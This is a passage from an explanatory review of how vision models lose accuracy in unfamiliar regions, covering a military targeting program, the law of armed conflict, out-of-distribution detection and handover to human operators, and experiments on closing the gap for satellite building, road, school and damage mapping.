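A low-flying drone sees walls as well as roofs, and its height and viewing angle change constantly.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021) describes rules for small drones on missions such as searching for victims. The drone would bring in its operator when its vision model's reliability fell below a set level, or when the training data did not cover the surroundings well enough. The paper presents a design, so it gives no figure for how much accuracy a drone loses in an unfamiliar town.

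The Nacala models described earlier, which did a related task, stayed accurate on metal and thatched roofs in a settlement left out of training. But that settlement is in the same city as the others, and the models worked on finished overhead images. A drone landing between houses or looking for people would also need to recognise wires, walls and moving objects. This evidence doesn't show how large the regional gap is for landing, inspection or search.

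### A targeting model that was confidently wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program, as recounted by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time on the new data, although it was confident of being right 90 per cent of the time.

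The 90 per cent was therefore the program's own confidence, not its accuracy in an earlier test. If it made 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, a user who trusted the scores would expect about 90 to be right, but only about 25 would be. Raising the confidence threshold might not help much, because many of the wrong detections could score as high as the right ones.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not mention a change of region. The case is evidence that a targeting model can fail badly under new conditions without becoming less confident, but not that unfamiliar buildings or terrain caused the failure. It also comes from an officer's remarks, which gave no sample size or definition of accuracy. The drop is plausible because the building detectors tested on Atlanta also lost much of their accuracy when the viewing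 angle changed.

The usual remedy is to collect more data, but this is harder for militaries than for car companies. Pedestrians and street lights are easy to photograph from every side, while pictures of another country's missiles are scarce and may mostly come from one angle. Developers sometimes supplement them with artificial images, which creates another difference between the training data and the images the model processes in use.

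### Testing and the law of armed conflict

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that weapons with modern AI may fail in unfamiliar environments even after varied training. Developers adjust a system repeatedly and keep the version that does best in their tests. If all the tests take place in temperate Europe, they keep the version that works best there, and it may do worse in the tropics or East Asia even if its training data included those places.

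In a hypothetical example, version A of a model identifies 90 per cent of targets correctly in Europe and 60 per cent in the tropics, while version B identifies 88 per cent in Europe and 85 per cent in the tropics. Developers who test only in Europe will choose A. More training data from the tropics may not prevent this mistake, but testing both versions on a tropical region held out of training would reveal it.

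Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument fits what is known about machine learning, but their European weapon is hypothetical, and so is their example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. For the desert example, they cite a study of how drivers understand automated cars when someone has tampered with a stop sign, and an essay on AI errors. Neither measures a weapon's accuracy in a desert. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call for international testing standards that would include minimum performance after a change of context. Such tests would provide the missing accuracy figures.

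These errors matter under the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. The principle of proportionality prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties fall on people, who can't fulfil them without some idea of how the weapon will behave.

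In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Viveros Álvarez (2024) objects even to systems that only propose targets and leave the decision to people. She argues that staff under time pressure tend to accept a system's proposals without checking them thoroughly, a tendency known as automation bias. A person's approval may then be a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

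Her other main objection is that even a low error rate can put thousands of civilians at risk when a system proposes targets faster than people could. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 proposals contain 100 wrong targets on average. She also doubts that existing legal reviews of new weapons are enough for systems that keep changing as they learn, because a success rate measured before use may no longer apply. Her examples of brittle behaviour are hypothetical. In one, fighters misuse a single ambulance or school bus and the system begins to treat all such vehicles as targets.

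Trumbull (2025) responds to this kind of concern in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, though not directly to her post. He argues that the law requires commanders to make reasonable judgements in good faith, based on what they know or should know, but does not require certainty. Long-range conventional weapons also involve uncertainty, because circumstances can change between launch and impact.

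Trumbull imagines a drone that searches an area and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. In his example, tests show that it recognises 99 per cent of them but also mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for armoured vehicles. He considers this legally problematic at first sight, but suggests that commanders could reduce the danger by using the weapon only at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked.

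His percentages are invented, but they show why limiting the area can be effective. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, the weapon would attack an average of 9.9 armoured vehicles and 10 buses. In a smaller area with the same 10 armoured vehicles but only 2 buses, it would attack an average of 0.2 buses. If buses in a new region looked more like armoured vehicles and the error rate rose to 40 per cent, it would attack an average of 40 buses in the large area and 0.8 in the small one. The limit on area would still prevent most of the harm, even though the test results no longer applied.

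Such limits depend on accurate information about where civilians are. If commanders relied on a building map that left out a village, as some of the maps discussed earlier do, their exclusion zones would leave it out too. A limit can also create a distribution shift. Fewer people are on the buses at night, but a vision system tested in daylight may be less accurate in the dark. Both problems are inferred, not reported, but they suggest that systems should be tested in the region where commanders intend to use them and under the same limits.

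### Detecting unfamiliar input and handing over control

One safeguard is out-of-distribution detection, in which the system detects when its input differs too much from its training data. A simple version summarises each training image as a list of numbers, records which values are normal, and raises an alarm when a new image's distance from those values exceeds a threshold.

As a simplified example, suppose two numbers describe each image, one for straight edges and one for greenness. In the source region both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently along a bell curve. The distance of an image with values a and b is:

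distance = √(a² + b²)

A threshold of 3 would flag about 1 per cent of source images, since e^(−9/2) = 0.011. A snow-covered street with values of −1 and −4 has a distance of 4.1, so it is flagged too. Practical systems may use hundreds of numbers from inside a neural network, but they also require choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images and raises more false alarms.

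The shift can also occur within the same region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car that takes a tunnel because the bridge on its planned route is closed.

*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) proposes that developers measure how accuracy falls as data move away from the training set and find the level of shift beyond which the system is no longer safe. Past that level, the system would have to stop or give control to a person. The paper demonstrates this rule on a toy image task, so it remains untested on roads or in the air. A single level may also be hard to find for regional shift, because the distances between regions described earlier predict accuracy loss only roughly, and two regions at the same distance could carry very different risks.

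A detector can recognize a change in conditions when the change is conspicuous. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a test in a flight simulator, where a neural network steered an aircraft along a runway using camera images. When day changed to night, the detector raised an alarm before the steering system failed. It gave no false alarms when conditions stayed the same. The researchers warn that nobody can guarantee how quickly a detector will respond to every possible change. In the Air Force case, the switch from a slanted to a near-vertical view would probably have been conspicuous enough to detect, even though the program's confidence gave no warning.

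An alarm that flags unfamiliar input helps only if a person can take over in time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation. A drone may be able to hover while it waits. A weapon could call off its attack, but it may be unable to contact an operator, since weapons are made autonomous partly so that they can work where communications are poor. In a new region, much of the input may be unfamiliar, so the system might raise alarms all day and need a person almost constantly. Its operators might then raise the threshold until the alarms stopped, which would also remove the protection.

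Out-of-distribution detection would miss some errors at any reasonable threshold because the input looks familiar. In the example with two numbers, a village of thatched houses might have values of −0.5 and 1, a distance of about 1.1, because from above it resembles the scattered trees in the training images. The model would label the houses as trees, and the detector would not flag the image. The detector checks whether an appearance is common in the training data, so it cannot detect that the same appearance has a different meaning in the new region.

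The car detectors may have a similar problem. Lidar captures only one side of a car, so the model has to estimate the hidden length from the cars in its training data. From behind, an American pickup might produce much the same points as a shorter German vehicle. The input would look normal, but the predicted box would be too short. An alarm could also fail when one unfamiliar object takes up a small part of an otherwise familiar image, or when the alarm relies on features from a network that has learned to ignore the relevant difference.

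Checking the flagged images cannot reveal these errors either. To find them, people who know the target region would have to label a random sample of the unflagged images and compare their labels with the model's output.

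## Experiments on closing the gap

Remedies for the regional gap range from training on many other places, which requires no data from the target region, to labelling part of the target region by hand. These labels can be used to correct a model as well as test it.

### Training on more places

*Building High Resolution Maps for Humanitarian Aid and Development* (Bonafilia, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook widened the training data for its population maps. The model classifies image patches of about 1,000 square metres by whether they contain a building, but does not draw building outlines.

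The researchers started with about a million patches that people had labelled, from at least 50 countries and territories. They then used OpenStreetMap to build a training set 100 times larger. Volunteers seldom mark a building where there is none, but they leave many buildings out, so an empty part of the map is weak evidence of empty ground. The researchers therefore used different rules for the two kinds of patch:

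- A patch counted as having a building if OpenStreetMap showed a house there and a program found straight edges in the image. In a sparsely built part of the Sahara, 996 of 1,000 such patches were correct.
- A patch counted as empty if OpenStreetMap showed no house and a model trained on the hand-labelled patches gave it a low score. Using hand-labelled test images from each region, the researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 1 per cent of these patches should contain a building.

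Both rules could make the new model worse at finding thatched houses. A round hut has few straight edges, so a patch with only round huts might never become a training example. The second rule allows some errors. Most regions supplied 400,000 patches, half of them labelled empty, so up to 2,000 of the "empty" patches could contain a building. As with Google's self-training, the new model could repeat the first model's errors. The paper does not report results by roof type.

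The table gives the mean F1 over 73 regions, with each region counting equally.

| Training data | Network | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| More limited data, from an earlier global project | Earlier segmentation-based method | 0.818 |
| 1 million hand-labelled patches | 18 layers | 0.907 |
| About 30 million patches labelled with OpenStreetMap | 50 layers | 0.914 |
| OpenStreetMap patches, then hand-labelled ones | 50 layers | 0.920 |

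Most of the improvement, 0.089 out of 0.102, came at the first step, when both the method and the data changed. At the second step, the network also grew from 18 to 50 layers, so the extra labels may not account for all of the 0.007 gain.

The paper also gives separate scores for 55 regions. Some of the earlier model's worst results were in wealthy northern countries. The model trained on hand labels raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.87 in Norway and from 0.33 to 0.78 in Iceland, but the earlier model was slightly better in Indonesia and Vietnam.

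Of these 55 regions, 25 had no hand-labelled training patches, so they serve as a held-out test for the second model. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Regions | Earlier model | Hand labels | OpenStreetMap labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with hand-labelled training patches | 0.748 | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 25 without | 0.875 | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.929 |

The model trained on hand labels scored 0.918 in regions that had supplied none. Training with the OpenStreetMap set, which included patches from all 25 of these regions, raised their average by only 0.005. Training on 50 or more other regions therefore seems to have left little regional gap for local labels to close. But these regions were also easier for the earlier model, and many have neighbours in the training set. Mali, for instance, borders Senegal and Niger, which both supplied hand labels.

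The task is also easier than mapping houses. If a patch contains one metal-roofed house and four thatched huts, the model gets full credit for detecting the metal roof alone, so these scores could stay high even if the model missed most of the huts.

Bonafilia and colleagues also compared a model trained on 78 regions with one trained on millions of labels from nine regions in sub-Saharan Africa. The 78-region model did better everywhere, including in those nine regions. This is evidence that varied data helps, but the 78-region training set may also have been larger.

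They found a similar pattern with roads. They trained one model on DeepGlobe, a dataset covering Thailand, India and Indonesia, and another on OpenStreetMap roads from almost every part of the world with good coverage. On five test sets from elsewhere, the DeepGlobe model had a mean IoU of 0.218 and the global model 0.355. In Khartoum, the scores were 0.184 and 0.312. Variety was not the global model's only advantage, because its training set was more than 1,000 times larger by area and probably included roads near some of the test cities.

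On DeepGlobe's test images, the local model scored 0.618 and the global model 0.565. Fine-tuning the global model on DeepGlobe labels raised its score to 0.635. Local labels therefore still helped a model already trained on most of the world.

### When more countries did not help

Maduako, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated School Location Mapping at Scale from Satellite Imagery*, got a different result when they trained models for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to find schools. Each model predicts whether a satellite image covering 300 by 300 metres contains a school. They trained six models on one country each, two on groups of African countries and one on all the countries together.

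| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Single countries | 0.87–0.94 |
| West Africa | 0.91 |
| East Africa | 0.92 |
| All countries | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that the regional models did better than both the national models and the global one. The scores in the table do not establish this, because each model was validated on images from its own training countries, and the global model may have had harder images. The national model for Rwanda, at 0.94, also scored higher than the regional model for East Africa.

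Better evidence comes from Kenya, where more than 14,000 known schools had not been used in training. The East African model, trained on Kenya and Rwanda, marked fewer places as schools than the Kenyan model, but found more schools that were missing from the records. It was also trained on about 50 per cent more images, so the improvement may not have come from the variety of schools. Nobody had checked the global model's detections in Kenya.

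In Ghana and Uzbekistan, which supplied no training data, the models found 17 and 29 per cent of known schools respectively, according to the paper, compared with 43 to 79 per cent in six countries that had supplied training data. But these percentages don't all match the paper's counts of rediscovered schools. Dividing those counts by the number of known schools gives 17 per cent for Ghana, 25 per cent for Uzbekistan and 14 to 67 per cent for the other six. On that calculation, the models did worse in Niger, which had supplied training data, than in Ghana.

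Schools may also be harder to recognise across countries than buildings in general. The researchers looked for sports fields, groups of matching roofs and large U-shaped or L-shaped blocks, which depend on how each country builds its schools. They warn that their models may miss schools that look like the houses around them, which could particularly affect poorer districts.

### Labelling part of the scene

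A city government that wants a map of its own buildings can use a model that works only in that city. In *Fast building segmentation from satellite imagery and few local labels* (2022), Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues trained separate models for satellite images of Amman, Jordan, from 2010 and 2020. Each model only had to handle images of one city, taken by one type of satellite at nearly the same time.

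For the 2010 images, they annotated 437 buildings, 31 sections of road and 59 areas of other background within an area of 4 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the scene. At their average rate of six annotations a minute, these 527 would take about an hour and a half. Drawing all the training and test outlines for both years took an estimated five hours.

The researchers trained a U-Net from scratch and ignored unlabelled pixels. Because most annotations were isolated buildings, the network had few examples of the gaps between neighbouring buildings. They therefore treated a 2-metre ring around each outlined building as background. On average, this raised F1 from 0.649 to 0.710 on the 2020 images but made no difference on the 2010 images.

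The table compares the local models with three existing ones. A building counts as found if the model marks at least 70 per cent of its pixels. R² compares the number of predicted buildings with the number people counted in 29 squares, each 200 metres wide.

| Model | Recall, 2010 | R², 2010 | Recall, 2020 | R², 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SpaceNet | 99.7% | 0.00 | 99.6% | 0.05 |
| Trained on CrowdAI | 90.7% | 0.76 | 89.1% | 0.67 |
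| Trained on Urban3D | 21.2% | 0.05 | 25.5% | 0.01 |
| Trained on local labels | 86.9% | 0.93 | 83.7% | 0.84 |

The SpaceNet model found nearly every building because it marked almost everything as a building. The CrowdAI model made many false detections and often merged neighbouring buildings, so its higher recall did not produce a better count. Fine-tuning one of these models on the Amman labels might have worked better than training from scratch, but Robinson and colleagues did not try it.

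A model can reach a high R² and still miss most buildings. A simple classifier that used only pixel colour also reached 0.76 in 2010, although it found just 21 per cent of the buildings. The local model's results are convincing because both its recall and R² were high, but the study did not measure precision across the whole city.

The researchers also trained models on smaller samples of their labels. F1 kept rising until all the labels were used, while R² levelled off at about 100 to 200 annotations. Results differed widely between samples of the same size, and some sets of 100 did very well, so which buildings are labelled may matter more than how many. In a district with mixed roof types, labelling examples of each type would probably work better than labelling the nearest hundred houses.

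This method takes little work for one scene, but each new scene may need new labels. Robinson and colleagues drew another 367 annotations for 2020. Their program deletes every outline smaller than 30 square metres, which would remove a hut 5 metres across even if the network detected it perfectly. That threshold would have to be lower for a village of small houses. The disaster platform HASTE applies a similar method to images of each new disaster.

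### Labels from nearby villages

Sometimes the target area has no labels, but a few places near it do. In *Rethink Geographical Generalizability with Unsupervised Self-Attention Model Ensemble* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether such nearby labels were enough to find buildings missing from OpenStreetMap in Cameroon. They trained a detector on 6,272 buildings in Tanzania, then fine-tuned eight copies, each on a different small area in Cameroon with 40 to 116 labelled buildings. They tested all eight on a nearby area with 1,811 buildings.

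| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania only | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on one nearby area, average of eight | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| All eight combined, equal weights | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| All eight combined, attention weights | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The Tanzanian model was right almost every time it marked a building, but it missed 86 per cent of the buildings. With a lower threshold, it might have found some of these without new labels. The paper does not show the Tanzanian model's results at lower thresholds, so the gain from fine-tuning may look larger than it would if the starting model's threshold had been better adjusted.

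The number of labels predicted F1 poorly here too. According to the paper's table, the best of the eight models scored 0.82 with 45 labeled buildings, while the worst scored 0.58 with 61. The model with the most labeled buildings, 116, scored 0.69.

To combine the eight models, Li and colleagues merged overlapping boxes and gave some models more weight than others. To get these attention weights, they placed an image from the test area in the middle of a larger picture and surrounded it with images from the eight labelled areas. A pretrained network called DINO processed the whole picture and calculated how strongly each part should influence the others. These values became the weights, so areas that DINO related more closely to the test image had more influence on the final map.

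Combining the models with equal weights already raised F1 to 0.84, so most of the improvement over a single fine-tuned model came from combining models. But the combination draws on all 524 labelled buildings in the eight areas. Li and colleagues did not train one model on all 524, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the extra labels or from combining models. They also chose the threshold for the combined models to keep precision above 95 per cent, apparently using labels from the test area, which would not be available in a real unmapped area.

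### Training methods for regions without data

Domain generalisation aims to prepare a model for a new region without using any data from it. Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled images from the target region. *CoDEx* (2025), a study of satellite models in new places, tests both approaches. Its adaptation methods, which include DANN, train further on the test images without their labels. DANN gave no improvement in the land-use experiment described earlier.

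*Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders* (2025) describes a method called D3G, which gives a network several output layers, called heads, for different groups of training data. For a new image, the method weights each head's prediction by how closely its group is related to the image's own group. In a simplified example, the heads for Africa, Asia and Europe give a patch building scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

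0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71

When researchers apply D3G to geography, they group data by continent. This is coarse, since Cairo and a village in Zambia would belong to the same group although their buildings have little in common. Location encoders, such as GeoCLIP's, can describe places in finer detail.

In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) examined whether generalisation methods work. They built DSGR, a dataset of satellite images grouped by geographic region, and used it to test models, some trained on one region and others on several. They were particularly concerned about regions with little data, such as Africa and Oceania.

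The recent generalisation methods all performed about equally poorly. Ordinary training, with no special treatment of regions, did better than even the newest of them when it started from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions. The starting network therefore seems to have mattered more than the special training methods.

DSGR tests image classification, so the ranking could differ when the task is outlining small houses. The result is still a reason to try ordinary training on a good pretrained network before a more complicated method.

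### Large pretrained models

A network pretrained on images from around the world may already have learned features that suit the target region. Its pretraining images may also include some from that region, so a region missing from the final training data isn't necessarily new to the network.

Pretraining does not always help. In Amman, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, averaged an F1 of 0.67 on the 2010 images, while networks trained from scratch averaged 0.77. Many of the pretrained networks memorised the few labels almost perfectly but produced meaningless predictions elsewhere in the scene.

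*CrossEarth* (2024), which presents a large pretrained model and 32 segmentation tests, shows how much the choice of network can matter. In two tests with aerial images of the German towns of Potsdam and Vaihingen, S12-MoCo, a network pretrained on Sentinel images, had IoUs of 0.24 and 0.38 for buildings, while DAFormer, which was designed for domain adaptation, had 0.83 and 0.67. Sentinel images are much coarser than aerial photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

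*Smart Transfer* (Li, Zou and colleagues, April 2026) tested a newer network, DINOv3, on damage from the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey. DINOv3 had been pretrained on a very large collection of satellite images. The researchers kept the pretrained part fixed and trained only a small add-on that marks damaged pixels. They had 1,340 labelled image tiles from nine areas, at 30 cm per pixel.

The first experiment compared DINOv3 with ordinary networks, using labels from all nine areas. Mean IoU here averages the scores for damaged pixels and for all other pixels.

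| Network | F1 for damaged buildings | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| YOLO-like network | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DINOv3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

DINOv3 did far better than the ordinary networks, but this comparison does not measure the regional gap, because the training labels covered every area. The researchers then trained DINOv3 on eight areas and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each area in turn. Its average mean IoU was 0.685, about the same as with labels from all nine. They did not test the ordinary networks this way, so it is unknown whether those would have lost more.

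The small gap may also reflect how similar the areas were. All nine are in south-eastern Turkey, the same earthquake damaged them, and one pair of satellites took the images. Li and colleagues call the experiments preliminary for this reason and write that tests across different disasters will be essential. Other large pretrained models have done worse on harder transfers. GLIP and Grounding DINO lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in the American flood tests by Al-Emadi and colleagues.

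*Smart Transfer* also proposes two ways to improve the training. The better one groups the network's descriptions of source pixels into 32 typical kinds of damage and 32 of undamaged surface. Training then gives extra weight to pixels whose closest group agrees with their label, which should make the model rely on patterns that recur across areas. Mean IoU rose from 0.685 to 0.693, but scores varied by more than 0.03 between repetitions, so the gain could be chance. Fine-tuning the unmodified version on ten examples from the target area raised its score only to 0.688.

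Results were much worse on a fully labelled district of Kahramanmaraş with 900 building outlines. The model trained on the other eight areas had a precision of 0.96 but found only 22 per cent of the damaged buildings. The clustering method raised this to 30 per cent but lowered precision to 0.91. The method's F1 was 0.46 in this district, compared with 0.67 on the selected tiles from the same city.

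The threshold may again be part of the problem. Li and colleagues kept pixels that scored above 0.5, and the high precision suggests that a lower threshold could have found more damage without too many false alarms. When they trained on only two areas, every version with the new methods did worse in this district than the unmodified model, with an F1 of 0.28 to 0.31 compared with 0.33.

### What each remedy needs from the target region

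The table lists these results alongside the remedies from earlier sections. The gains come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes can't be used to rank the remedies. A model that starts with a very low score also has more room to improve. "Nothing" means that no data from the target region was used for training, though every test still needed labels to score the result.

| Needed from the target region | Remedy | Test | Change measured |
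|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hand labels from at least 50 other regions, with a new method | 25 regions, Bonafilia and colleagues | F1 0.875 → 0.918 |
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | Image classification, Al-Emadi and colleagues | Recent methods similar and weak |
| Nothing | Grouping typical damaged and undamaged pixels | Nine Turkish areas, Li and colleagues | Mean IoU 0.685 → 0.693 |
| Average car sizes | Resizing cars in the training data | German model on American roads | Average precision 11.9 → 53.3 |
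| Unlabelled images | Self-training | Google's African images | Mean average precision up 0.057 |
| Unlabelled images | Recalculating network averages, combined with averaging weights | Eight new disasters | Overall score 0.44 → 0.59 |
| OpenStreetMap labels and some hand-labelled images | Larger training set and deeper network | 73 regions, Bonafilia and colleagues | Mean F1 0.907 → 0.914 |
| A few labels nearby | Fine-tuning on 40 to 116 buildings | Cameroon, Li and colleagues | F1 0.24 → 0.71 on average |
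| A few labels nearby | Combining eight fine-tuned models | Cameroon, Li and colleagues | F1 0.24 → 0.87 |
| A few labels | Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on ten examples | Nine Turkish areas, Li and colleagues | Mean IoU 0.685 → 0.688 |
| A few labels | New model from 527 annotations | Amman, 2010, Robinson and colleagues | R² 0.93, against 0.76 for the best ready-made model |
| Many labels | Hand labels from the region and many others, with a new method | 30 regions, Bonafilia and colleagues | F1 0.748 → 0.890 |
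| Many labels | Adding a neighbouring country's schools | Kenya, Maduako and colleagues | More unrecorded schools found, no F1 on a shared test |
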